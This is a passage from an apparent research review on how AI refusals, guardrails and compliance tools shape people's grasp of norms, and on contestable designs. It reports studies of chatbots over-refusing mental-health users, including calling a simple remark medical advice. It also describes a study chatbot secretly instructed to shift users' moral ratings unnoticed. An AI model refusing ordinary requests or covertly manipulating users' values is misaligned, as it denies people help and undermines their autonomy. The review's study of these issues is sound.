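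A company that trained its models purely to please users would therefore teach them to conceal their refusals. When Zheng and colleagues tested nine models, partial compliance was less common than the other kinds of refusal. The reward models they tested, programs that score a model's replies during training, often ranked it last. Zheng and colleagues regard this as a failure to give users what they want, and recommend partial compliance as a way to stay safe without annoying people. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep people using the product, but it is probably lucky for people's understanding of norms that the reward models gave low scores to the replies users preferred.

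Another result seems more directly relevant to norms. The style of a response strongly predicted whether participants thought the model had acted ethically, even after Zheng and colleagues controlled for the purpose of the request, which itself made almost no difference. They conclude that users' ethical judgements "are not fixed, but shaped by model behavior".

This claim is fair if it refers to judgements about how a chatbot should behave, but extending it to people's views about the underlying norm would be a big step. Participants rated how the model had handled a request, and people tend to think well of whatever has just pleased them. Somebody who approves of a tactful answer about offensive jokes hasn't necessarily changed their mind about offensive jokes. The participants were also acting, and the researchers couldn't check whether they stayed in character. A person who is only pretending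 to want to insult people has little reason to think about whether doing so is wrong.

### When the refusals keep coming

Zheng and colleagues showed each person each kind of refusal only once. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, varied the number of refusals people saw. They gave 599 people 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with ready-made AI replies. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals, and the rest were either correct or plausible but false. Some refusals stated only that the system was unable to answer, while others added that it hadn't found enough information or had found conflicting information.

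| Refusals among the 18 replies | Satisfaction with refusals, no explanation (1 to 5) | Satisfaction with refusals, explanation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Explaining refusals made people noticeably less unhappy when refusals were rare, but when they were more common, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. People who got four refusals saw each of the two explanations twice, so perhaps they stopped paying attention once the explanations looked like boilerplate. This would be a problem for anyone who hopes to teach norms through refusals, because the users with the most opportunities to learn would have stopped reading the explanations.

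However, satisfaction is a poor guide to what people learn. The participants were happier with a false answer than with a refusal, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Someone could likewise dislike a refusal and still learn a lot from it.

Nahar and colleagues also tested whether people trust a system's answers more when it sometimes declines to answer, since refusing might make it seem more careful. Participants who saw refusals rated the other answers as no more accurate than participants who saw none did. Extra trust would have been misplaced in this experiment, because half of those answers were false. But the result suggests that people don't automatically think about why a system refuses.

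### What refused users say

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had turned to chatbots for help with their mental health and so, unlike people who rate ready-made replies, had something at stake. It surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the surveyed users had experienced a refusal themselves, so the study is evidence of what can happen, not of how often it happens.

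The norm behind these refusals mainly applies to chatbots, which shouldn't stand in for a doctor or try to handle a crisis alone. A person does nothing wrong by talking to one about their troubles, but users often took the refusals as a judgement on themselves. One said the first refusals made her feel ashamed, as though she had brought up something improper. Another had only mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He felt it was no longer on his side and began to worry about what would happen to the things he had told it. The reply could hardly have taught him what counts as medical advice, because he hadn't asked for any.

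The woman who had felt ashamed had come to prefer flat refusals to softer ones that change the subject, because "they're easy to identify". She said the soft ones may seem gentler to newcomers, but over time they become "camouflaged" and make it harder to work out what is going on. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite. The difference may be that she had met both kinds many times, though she is only one person. She learned from a flat refusal that something she said had set off the system, which helps her to predict refusals but not to understand what they are for.

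Some users later changed their minds about the refusals. One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject and told him to seek help, but he eventually decided the refusal had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so he could follow the advice. Another user came to see the refusal as a machine trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help. A third switched from ChatGPT to Gemini.

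The survey supports the same conclusion. Users and professionals read accounts of refusals and rated their effects on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average rating was 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07, or roughly neutral, for long-term effects. The accounts came from news stories and Reddit posts, where people mostly describe bad experiences. Still, people might accept the reason for a refusal only the following week, and an experiment that questions them a few seconds after the refusal could easily miss this.

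The professionals thought chatbots gave up too soon. One discussed a case in which a user asked where to find methamphetamine. She said a clinician would ask what the person hoped to get from it, and might learn that a landlord had offered to waive the rent in exchange for the drug. Users also wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing. Asking first seems sensible, though it can do harm in some cases.

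### A robot that asks which computer to destroy

In 2018, robots that understood speech usually asked for clarification as soon as they detected an ambiguous phrase, before checking whether the request was acceptable. A robot could ask which of two people its owner wanted it to hit, and refuse only after it got an answer. The question suggests that the robot is willing to hit at least one of them.

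Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, tested how a robot's clarifying question affects people's moral judgements. They asked 47 people to imagine a robot in front of two computers that were important laboratory equipment. Participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible), and the average was 2.38. Participants then imagined telling the robot to "destroy the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the one on the right. Their average rating rose to 3.83.

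Everyone in that study imagined the same conversation, so the ratings might have risen just because people answered the question twice. Jackson and Williams, in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, added a comparison group and replaced the written story with videos of a real robot. Half of the 58 viewers saw a person ask the robot to knock over "the computer", and half saw the person ask it to inspect one. In both videos the robot asked which computer. Viewers who had heard the destructive request became more accepting of knocking over a computer, and the change was about one standard deviation larger than in the other group, which is a large effect. But Jackson and Williams point out that the person's request alone could have caused this. An action may seem more acceptable after a colleague has calmly asked for it.

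Jackson and Williams's next experiment, reported in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), mostly settles that point. They wrote software that makes a robot consider each possible meaning of a request before it answers. In their videos, a man alone in an office decides that he deserves a bonus and asks the robot to steal the cash box. With the old software, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. With the new software, it says that it can't steal either because stealing is forbidden. The 80 viewers all heard the same request, but those who saw the refusal judged the theft less permissible, so the robot's reply must have made the difference.

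Jackson and Williams didn't ask for ratings before the video and had no third group that saw a neutral reply, so, as they acknowledge, the refusal may have strengthened the norm or only avoided weakening it. The phrase "weaken human moral norms" also goes further than the results. Viewers of the earlier video may have decided that the computers weren't valuable, or that the robot's makers had a good reason for allowing it to knock things over. Either belief could have changed their ratings without reducing their respect for property. All the ratings came straight after the scenario, so it is unknown whether the change outlasted the survey.

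Even so, the cash-box experiment is unusually good evidence that a machine's refusal can affect what people think is right. The refusal was clumsy and gave no reason, but it did state what was wrong with the request. A bare "I can't do that" might not have had the same effect.

The studies count against only some kinds of question. Suppose a user asks for Dana's address and the assistant replies, "Do you mean the Dana in Leeds or the Dana in York?" This repeats the robot's mistake, because it implies that the assistant will look one of them up. Asking "Do you need it to deliver court papers?" instead suggests that the purpose matters and hints at an exception. The users whom Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted to be asked what they meant, which is more like the second kind of question.

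### Advice with and without reasons

The robot told its viewers that stealing was forbidden but didn't explain why. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested whether giving reasons makes moral advice more influential. It used a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path.

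Participants first read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. ChatGPT wrote the advice, but the researchers told some participants only that it came from a moral advisor. They also deleted ChatGPT's argument from the advice some participants saw, leaving only the verdict. The results cover the 1,269 people who could afterwards identify both the advisor and the advice.

| Source of the advice | Said pushing was right, after advice in favour | Said pushing was right, after advice against | Difference |
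|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The advice had a very large effect, and adding reasons did not increase it. Advice without reasons had a slightly larger effect, though the differences could be due to chance. Participants who followed ChatGPT's advice did find it more plausible when it came with an argument, rating it 4.31 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 3.49 without one.

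Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find such a dilemma distressing and take the advice because it offers a way out. If the advice comes with an argument, they suggest, people use it afterwards to justify what they have already decided. Howell had a similar worry about his imaginary morality app, which gave people right answers that they couldn't defend. Unlike the app's answers, ChatGPT's were unreliable, since it had given arguments for both sides.

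These results are less discouraging for refusals that give reasons than they look. ChatGPT wrote the advice in December 2022, soon after its release, and by the time Krügel and colleagues wrote up their results, it no longer took sides on this dilemma. Current models can argue much better. The bridge case is also an odd test of the effect of reasons, because the story already makes the main ones obvious to everybody. Five is more than one, and pushing a stranger to his death is terrible. A refusal can give a reason that the user hadn't thought of.

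A more basic problem is that the researchers recorded only verdicts. Two people can both say that pushing is wrong even if only one of them can explain why or recognise the same problem elsewhere. Suppose participants had then considered a second case, in which a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Someone who had grasped an argument against using a person as a mere tool should have been able to apply it there, while someone who had only read "don't push" would have had to work out the new case from scratch. Applying an argument to a new case is Hills's fourth ability, and giving people reasons could improve it even if their verdicts about the bridge don't change.

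### Changes that last for weeks

People in the trolley experiment gave their judgement right after reading the advice, and might have changed their minds later that day. Two studies from 2026 followed people for longer.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's moral outlook influences the people who talk to it. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules that hold whatever the consequences (deontology), and the other favoured whatever would produce the most well-being overall (utilitarianism). In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged each again, and two weeks after that they judged them alone once more.

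All the dilemmas involve a harmful act. In ten of them the harm would do more good than it costs, and in the other ten it wouldn't. For example, someone might break a patient's confidence to prevent a murder in one case and to win an argument in another. Let *a* be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the harm isn't worth it, and *b* the share they reject when it is. The usual formulas for this method are:

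- utilitarian inclination: *U* = *a* − *b*
- deontological inclination: *D* = *b* ÷ (1 − *U*)

A person who rejects nine out of ten acts in the first group and six out of ten in the second has *U* = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and *D* = 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 0.86. If they later reject four out of ten in the second group and still reject nine out of ten in the first, *U* rises to 0.5 and *D* falls to 0.8.

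Talking with each chatbot raised the score that matched its outlook and left the other roughly unchanged. Both effects were still present two weeks later, but they were weaker. The gap between the two groups' deontological scores fell from 0.90 standard deviations right after the conversations to 0.53, and the gap in utilitarian scores fell less, from 0.98 to 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe the fading as slight, which understates it a little, and take the result as a sign of "deep internalization". People also judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may simply have remembered their answers, although the researchers chose the two-week interval to make this less likely.

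In the second experiment, 274 Americans talked to one of the chatbots or, as a control group, judged the dilemmas alone. Everyone then gave their opinion of 11 policies that a local government might introduce, including compulsory organ donation, government surveillance, restrictions on guns and freedom to have an abortion. According to the researchers' analysis, the rule-based chatbot raised people's deontological scores, which made them less willing to vote for each policy. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect.

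Lyu and colleagues think these people had become warier of any action that might cross a moral line, and so preferred the status quo. If so, it is hard to call the change better understanding. Someone who understands why it is wrong to use a person's body without consent has a reason to oppose compulsory organ donation, but that reason has little to do with gun restrictions. Participants rated the policies without giving reasons, so they may have had a separate objection to each one. But a shift in the same direction on all 11 looks more like general caution.

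Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people, mostly young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong, to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. Participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if a person had rated an act above five, and for strictness if below five. Participants discussed four other acts with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

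The table covers the 26 people whom the chatbot had pushed in both directions.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts where the chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Acts where the chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Acts with no moral discussion | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

High and low ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate things again. The acts with no moral discussion started near the middle, so they are a poor check on this drift, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. People rated the two chatbots about equally convincing and likeable. The researchers infer that participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them, though nobody seems to have asked them directly. The chatbot's effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers was small and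 inconsistent.

Before the conversations, these people rated the acts they thought serious 4.3 points higher than the ones they thought minor. Two weeks afterwards, the gap was only 2.3 points, a change that gets little attention in the study. If their first ratings were sensible, they had become worse at telling serious wrongs from minor ones, which is part of understanding a norm. The chatbot had been instructed to do this, so the result is no evidence about ordinary refusals. But over-refusal could conceivably have a similar effect, because an assistant that treats a request for a list of estate agents as gravely as a request for Dana's address also blurs the difference between them.

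Apart from that hint, both studies measured changes in which way people lean when they have to choose. The lasting shift that Lyu and colleagues found partly resembles internalising a norm, because people still leaned the chatbot's way when it was no longer there. But neither study tested whether people could explain the purpose of the rules they leaned towards.

### From persuasion to refusals

Refusals influence people's judgement much less than the conversations in these studies do. In Lyu and colleagues' first experiment, each person had about 49 exchanges with the chatbot, all about moral questions they had to answer. Someone who asks for an address and gets a one-sentence refusal is usually thinking about the address rather than the moral question behind the refusal.

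On the other hand, people may be willing to accept a refusal as a moral verdict. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which people rated AI above humans for upholding moral rules that someone else had made. Participants suspected AI of ulterior motives less than they suspected humans. But the company that writes the AI's rules can have motives of its own. One user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed heard flat refusals as a "corporate" message. Whether people see a refusal as impartial may depend on whether they are thinking of the AI or the company behind it.

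The experiments with robots and advice give fairly good evidence that a machine can change what people consider right without giving them a good reason. This makes it more plausible that a refusal could alert someone to a norm they hadn't thought about, and that an over-refusal could teach people a mistaken boundary. Which happens would depend largely on whether the refusal was right, and adding a reason might not protect people from a wrong refusal. The experiments provide almost no evidence on whether people lose their judgement through lack of practice, because none of them had people rely on an assistant for long enough to test this.

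No study seems to have measured how well people understand a norm after repeated refusals. Alongside their audit, Li and colleagues review user research on topics such as frustration, trust and whether a reply seems appropriate. The experiment by Nahar and colleagues comes closest because participants met several refusals in a row. But those refusals were about missing or conflicting information, so there was no moral norm to understand, and most participants finished in under 20 minutes.

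## Studies of developers who work under built-in rules

A developer who builds a product on an AI model may work under the same guardrails for months, far longer than the participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. Developers also make choices for everyone who uses their products, so if guardrails weaken their understanding of privacy, many other people could be harmed.

### Where somebody still has to decide

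A programmer who builds a staff directory on top of an AI model may encounter other people's decisions about privacy at several points.

| Guardrail | What happens to the directory | Who decided what privacy requires | What the programmer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | The model won't list home addresses | The company that trained the model | Whether to show things the model doesn't refuse, such as birthdays |
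| Ready-made filter | The filter blocks text that it classes as personal data | The filter's maker, who chose the categories | Which categories to switch on |
| App-store review | A reviewer rejects the app | The store | What the rejection means and how to fix the app |
| Compliance software, which checks whether a company is following the law | A warning appears about a missing consent notice | The software's maker | Whether an exception in the law applies |

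Ready-made guardrails differ in how much they let developers decide. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of guardrails that follow written policies, describes most guardrails as using fixed risk categories and standards. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, describes NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that lets developers write their own rules in a small programming language to keep a model off unwanted topics. A developer could write a rule against discussing colleagues' health, but she would have to work out whether it covers "Dana is out until Monday".

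Tax programs are the clearest success of software that applies legal rules, according to *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but even there "the rules compute, and the interpretation at the edges does not". A program can add up a taxpayer's deductions, but someone still has to decide whether the spare bedroom counts as a home office.

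*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that better engineering can't always remove the need for judgement. Suppose a model can produce any finite text. A guard program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. Some clear policies fail this test. One is "Never write a program that would delete the user's files", because no algorithm can work out what every possible program will do. A guard that blocks everything such a policy forbids must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. If it wrongly blocked only a finite number, listing them as exceptions would make the guard perfect, which is impossible.

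The proof doesn't show how often guardrails make mistakes in practice. A more ordinary problem with privacy is that the text a filter checks usually doesn't include the facts behind an exception, such as Dana's unpaid debt.

### What privacy meant to iPhone and Android developers

App stores allow a comparison between strict and loose enforcement. Apple's staff must approve an app before it goes on sale in the App Store. In the 2010s, Google asked Android developers to follow some privacy rules, but it did not commit to monitoring their apps and removed offending ones at its discretion.

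Shilton and Greene (2017), in *Linking Platforms, Practices, and Developer Ethics*, compared what developers said about privacy under the two systems. They searched two online forums, iPhoneDevSDK for Apple developers and XDA for Android developers, for threads that mentioned privacy and had at least two replies about it. They analysed all 155 threads from iPhoneDevSDK and every third thread of the 485 from XDA. Then they looked for the tasks that had started each conversation.

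On the Apple forum, privacy came up most often when developers were trying to get an app approved. Apple published its first review guidelines in September 2010, and discussions of privacy peaked the following year as developers tried to work out what the guidelines meant. These developers largely took their definition of privacy from Apple's guidance, which came down to telling users about data collection and getting their consent. Android developers saw privacy as a set of features that defend people against threats, from nosy friends to Google itself. They discussed it most often when someone was promoting an app with such features, but also when users complained. One parent asked why a children's painting app needed the child's location, and its developer removed the unnecessary permissions.

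Greene calls Apple's effect an "invisible fence" in *How do mobile devs make privacy work?* (Social Media Collective, 2017), which summarizes this article and a companion one. Developers kept working together to figure out what Apple meant by privacy, because its decisions could seem capricious. A small French company, for example, couldn't understand why Apple had rejected its call-recording app when a similar one was already on sale. These developers are like Hart's visitor to the church, who learns to predict how the congregation will react.

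But the Apple developers still understood the reasons for privacy. When a newcomer asked how to film people through their phones without their knowledge, experienced members objected that it would invade people's privacy and that Apple would probably reject it. Another developer, who opposed collecting location data that an app didn't need, specified that this was a personal opinion, not a statement about policy. Shilton and Greene found that developers on both forums defended privacy in much the same ways. They told cautionary tales about spyware and lawsuits, appealed to right and wrong, or gave practical reasons such as saving battery life.

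Apple's restrictions got developers arguing about privacy, partly because the developers had somewhere to argue. This counts against the idea that guardrails give people no occasion to think about a norm. But discussions became rarer after 2011, and Shilton and Greene think this was because newcomers could find old answers by searching. These newcomers may have learned what Apple allowed without having to defend a position of their own.

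Stricter enforcement also seems to have improved compliance. Shilton and Greene cite a test in which 25% of iPhone apps shared personally identifying information, compared with 49% of Android apps, and they believe Apple's review explains the difference. So Apple's developers may have protected users better while holding a narrower idea of privacy.

Enforcement may not have caused that narrower idea. XDA also attracted hobbyists who liked modifying their phones, and they might worry about Google regardless of what its app store did. The data also leave out developers who followed Apple's rules without ever discussing privacy, and they are the most likely to have complied without understanding.

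### Judgements hidden in compliance software

A developer whose app Apple rejects at least knows that somebody has made a decision, but with compliance software, even the managers responsible for following a rule may not know that anyone has made one. The American law professor Kenneth Bamberger argued this about banks' compliance software in *Technologies of Compliance*, which Caroline Bradley reviewed in 2009 for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

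Financial regulators had increasingly given banks broad principles for managing risk instead of detailed rules. Large banks are so complex that they need software to do this. The programmers who write it have to interpret the law, and they turn principles that call for judgement into fixed rules. Managers then apply these rules, perhaps without fully understanding how they differ from the law. Bamberger adds that several groups of specialists build these systems and communicate imperfectly, which makes the software itself a source of risk.

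A regulator might tell a bank to hold enough capital to survive serious losses. The bank's software might then calculate its "value at risk", which is the loss the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred. That figure could be $10 million whether the loss on the hundredth day would be $11 million or $11 billion. Somebody also has to choose which years of data to use, and years of rising house prices make mortgages look safe. A manager who sees only the final figure may never realise that somebody had to decide what "serious losses" meant.

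Automated systems failed to recognise risks to banks' capital before the 2008 financial crisis. Bradley notes that Britain's Turner Review, an official inquiry into the crisis, blamed regulators for going along with the market's over-reliance on complex models. But this isn't clear evidence that software eroded anyone's understanding. *Code, Crash, and Open Source*, another legal article on the models' failure, considers conflicts of interest as well as flaws in the models' design. A banker whose bonus depends on making more loans may understand the risk well and prefer software that doesn't show it.

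ProMarket's *When we outsource privacy compliance we may undermine privacy protection* extends the argument to companies that sell privacy software. When their engineers bury legal conclusions in code, people stop discussing privacy in words they understand, such as trust and creepiness. The staff directory's programmer might see a green tick beside "consent notice" and never ask whether her colleagues would find the directory creepy. *The Question Concerning Technology in Compliance* goes further and argues that technology and a culture of compliance undermine each other, so a company that insists on both may fail at both. That conclusion comes from philosophy and psychology, and data from companies would make it more convincing.

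*ComplianceNLP* (2026) describes a tool that looks for gaps between regulations and an organisation's own policies. At first, 34% of the analysts using it accepted its results without checking them independently. After the developers introduced weekly exercises and displayed a confidence level for each result, the share fell to 12%. The figures come from one institution with no comparison group, and analysts who check more don't necessarily understand the regulations better. Still, they suggest that people's reliance on compliance software depends a good deal on how their employer introduces it.

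### Workers who get around the safeguards

There seem to be few interview studies of the people who configure AI guardrails, so it is hard to say who usually writes a company's policy, how many of the company's developers could explain the reasons for it, or what they do when it blocks legitimate work.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) is fairly close to this topic. It examines how staff in security operations centres, who watch for attacks on an organisation's computers, view the use of language models in their work. The staff recommended safeguards such as human oversight and private hosting, but often hadn't put them in place. Evidently, people can know what a norm requires and still not build it into their systems.

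One participant reported that employees had forwarded data to their private email accounts to use ChatGPT despite company policy. If the policy was meant to keep data under the company's control, the workaround made things worse by also putting the data in private mailboxes. The employees may not have known what the policy was for, or they may have known and cared more about getting their work done. Explaining the policy would help in the first case, but giving them an approved tool would probably help more in the second. The study's design doesn't allow a closer look at how policies, roles and accountability affect one another.

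### Learning to program with an AI assistant

The evidence is much better on whether developers learn less when AI does part of their work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises with it. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts and on reading and debugging code.

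The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster, but everyone in it finished the second exercise, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the exercises and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned to recognise them.

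Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant.

| How people used the AI | Number of people | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check code or fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
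| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked for explanations did far better than people who handed over the work. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, also cautions that the quiz came shortly after the exercises and may not predict long-term learning. Even so, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites Shen and Tamkin's result as causal evidence, because it finds a change in how newer learners practise but can't show from its own data that AI caused it.

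The quiz tested understanding directly, unlike counts of speeding drivers or deleted comments. The result looks like the "Slower learning" pattern, in which people improve but less than they would have without help. However, it is only indirect evidence about norms, because the assistant did the developers' work for them, whereas a guardrail stops something from happening. The nearest equivalent for a guardrail is a programmer who stops checking for private information because she expects the guardrail to catch it.

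Even then, she would get very different feedback. Code that misuses Trio often fails within seconds, but a staff directory that reveals who is on sick leave runs without errors, and the programmer may hear nothing about it until a colleague complains. Programmers without a guardrail might therefore learn little about privacy from their mistakes, which would narrow the gap between the two groups. On the other hand, most programmers already know something about privacy, whereas Shen and Tamkin's participants were new to Trio, so the experiment couldn't test whether people lose understanding they already have.

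### Writing the policy oneself

Some newer guardrails leave more of the thinking to developers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two free models that sort content according to a policy the developer supplies. An ordinary filter learns from thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe, without being given the policy behind the labels. gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as input along with each piece of content, then gives a verdict and its reasoning. A developer who disagrees can edit the policy without retraining the model.

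The staff directory's programmer might start with the rule "Don't reveal private information about staff" and find that the model blocks "Dana is out until Monday". She might see from its reasoning that it counts every absence as health information. She would then have to decide whether she agrees, and might add that the directory can show that someone is away but not why. This would give her practice in applying a norm to new cases and working out its exceptions, which she would not get from a filter whose categories somebody else had fixed.

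But a developer could easily avoid it, because she doesn't have to write the policy she supplies, and OpenAI says that it can come from other sources. A busy programmer could paste in another company's policy and never read the model's reasoning. The reasoning also shows how the model applied the policy, not whether the policy is good. It may mislead her, since a language model "can provide a persuasive argument even when it is incorrect", as one of the security staff warned in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*.

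OpenAI tested whether the models' verdicts matched the correct labels, and *SafePyramid* examines how reliably guardrails follow written policies. Neither tests whether developers understand a norm better after writing a policy for it. OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive to run, and that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. A company that wants the best filter may therefore choose one that doesn't require its developers to write a policy.

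## Appeals, published rules and other designs that keep rules open to challenge

A programmer who writes her own guardrail policy can change it when it blocks something it shouldn't, but the people who use her staff directory can't, and may not know the policy exists. Some researchers and lawmakers want to give these users a way to object. This would restore some of the say in the rules that Brownsword wanted citizens to have. Arguing about a rule might also teach people what it is for.

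### What people need in order to contest a rule

Contestability is the practical ability of people subject to a rule or decision to question it and get it changed. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed research on the subject from 2016 to 2021 and drew up a list of features and working practices that make an AI system contestable. The parts that matter most for a refusal can be arranged as five steps:

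1. The person finds out that somebody has applied a rule to them, and that they can object.
2. They learn what the rule is and why anyone thinks it is a good one.
3. They can answer with facts or arguments of their own, and get a response.
4. A reviewer considers their answer, knows more than the system did, and has the power to change the outcome.
5. Repeated objections reach the people who write the rule and can lead them to change it.

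At step 2, Alfrink and colleagues want a justification of the decision as well as a description of how the system reached it. For example, "Our filter detected a request for personal data" describes how the system came to refuse, and adding "Someone could use the address to harass Dana" would justify the refusal. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI and found a similar distinction between descriptive and normative explanations.

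The legal scholar Marco Almada concentrated on step 4 in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019). His bare minimum, as quoted in *Designing for Contestation* (2021), is that users and third parties can "effectively seek human intervention" in an automated decision. But Almada also thinks that people should be able to object before a system makes any decisions about them. He draws on Mireille Hildebrandt, who wants people to be able to explore other ways of turning the same event or person into data. For example, a chatbot's designers might have a category for "locating a private individual" and none for "serving court papers". A user who can object only to individual refusals cannot dispute those categories. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed responses to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found that a majority had a narrower idea of contestability,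 something like an appeal after the event.

Diver (2022), in *Digisprudence*, makes the most ambitious argument. He thinks that because software shapes what people can do much as legislation does, it should meet comparable standards of legitimacy before release. His overarching requirement is contestability, which includes the ability to challenge the software in court. His example of what happens without it is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose bugs produced false shortfalls in branch accounts. The courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone had evidence that it wasn't, but Horizon cut off branch managers' access to the relevant logs as soon as it detected a shortfall. By Diver's count, more than 1,000 managers lost their livelihoods, and courts wrongly convicted over 900 of them.

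The Horizon case strongly supports contestability as a protection against mistakes, but it is no evidence that contestability improves anyone's grasp of a norm, since the managers already knew that stealing is wrong. People can also win an appeal by pointing out a factual error, without having any view about the rule.

The request for Dana's home address shows how far an ordinary refusal is from meeting the five requirements.

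| Step | Ordinary refusal | Refusal that the user could contest |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | "I can't help with that", which could mean a malfunction | The reply mentions a rule about private addresses and a way to object |
| Rule and reason | None, or "My guidelines don't allow it" | The reply explains that someone could use the address to harass Dana |
| Answer | The user can mention the court case, but the assistant can't check it | The user can send in the court's paperwork |
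| Review | Nobody looks at the case | A person checks the paperwork and tells the user how the court can arrange delivery |
| Changing the rule | The company may never know how many creditors it has turned away | The company counts them and adds advice about court papers to the refusal |

The user would probably learn most at the third step, where they have to say why the rule doesn't cover this case. To do that, they need some idea of what the rule is for. The objection can succeed without the reviewer handing over the address, because the creditor only needs the papers to reach Dana.

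None of the five steps includes Dana. They let the person whose request the system refused be heard, but the norm protects Dana, who doesn't know about the argument over their address. A fair review might have to ask Dana too, which would make it more like a small court case.

Some of the older advice is also out of date. Alfrink and colleagues report the view that people can't have a meaningful exchange of arguments with a machine, because it can explain how it reached a decision but not why the decision is right. Current chatbots can discuss at length why addresses are sensitive, but they have no authority to change the company's rule, even if a user wins the argument. Another suggestion is to let people change a system's inputs and see how the result changes. Chatbot users already do this by rewording their requests. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) notes that nobody had yet validated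 Alfrink and colleagues' framework and that practitioners would need more guidance to apply it.

### When the user should have the last word

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that when a machine refuses on moral or legal grounds, it should cite both the norm and the reasons for it. That is almost exactly what a user would need to understand the norm. They also propose which refusals a user should be able to override.

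| Why the machine refuses | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| It can't do the task | No |
| The task would endanger the user | Yes |
| The task would endanger other people or the surroundings | No |
| The task would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The machine has something more important to do | In an emergency |

To override a moral or legal refusal, the user would have to argue the point with the machine, show they understand which norm they are breaking, and accept liability.

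Dana's address falls under two of these headings. Handing it over is unethical, which would allow an override, but it also endangers Dana, which wouldn't. Slavkovik and colleagues rule out overrides where other people are in danger because those people can't consent to the risk. Dana can't consent either, so the refusal should presumably stand. The same reasoning would apply to most privacy norms, which exist because a breach can hurt someone who isn't there.

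The row on unethical tasks is harder to accept. One of the paper's examples is a robot that refuses to send phishing emails. Taken literally, the table would let a user insist that the robot send them, as long as the user took responsibility. But the user's taking responsibility does little for victims who will never find out who sent the emails.

Making people argue and then answer for the result, as with Gavaghan's emergency override for interlocks, is a promising way to teach. Slavkovik and colleagues have proposed the idea for debate but haven't tested it on anyone.

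### Experiments on appeals

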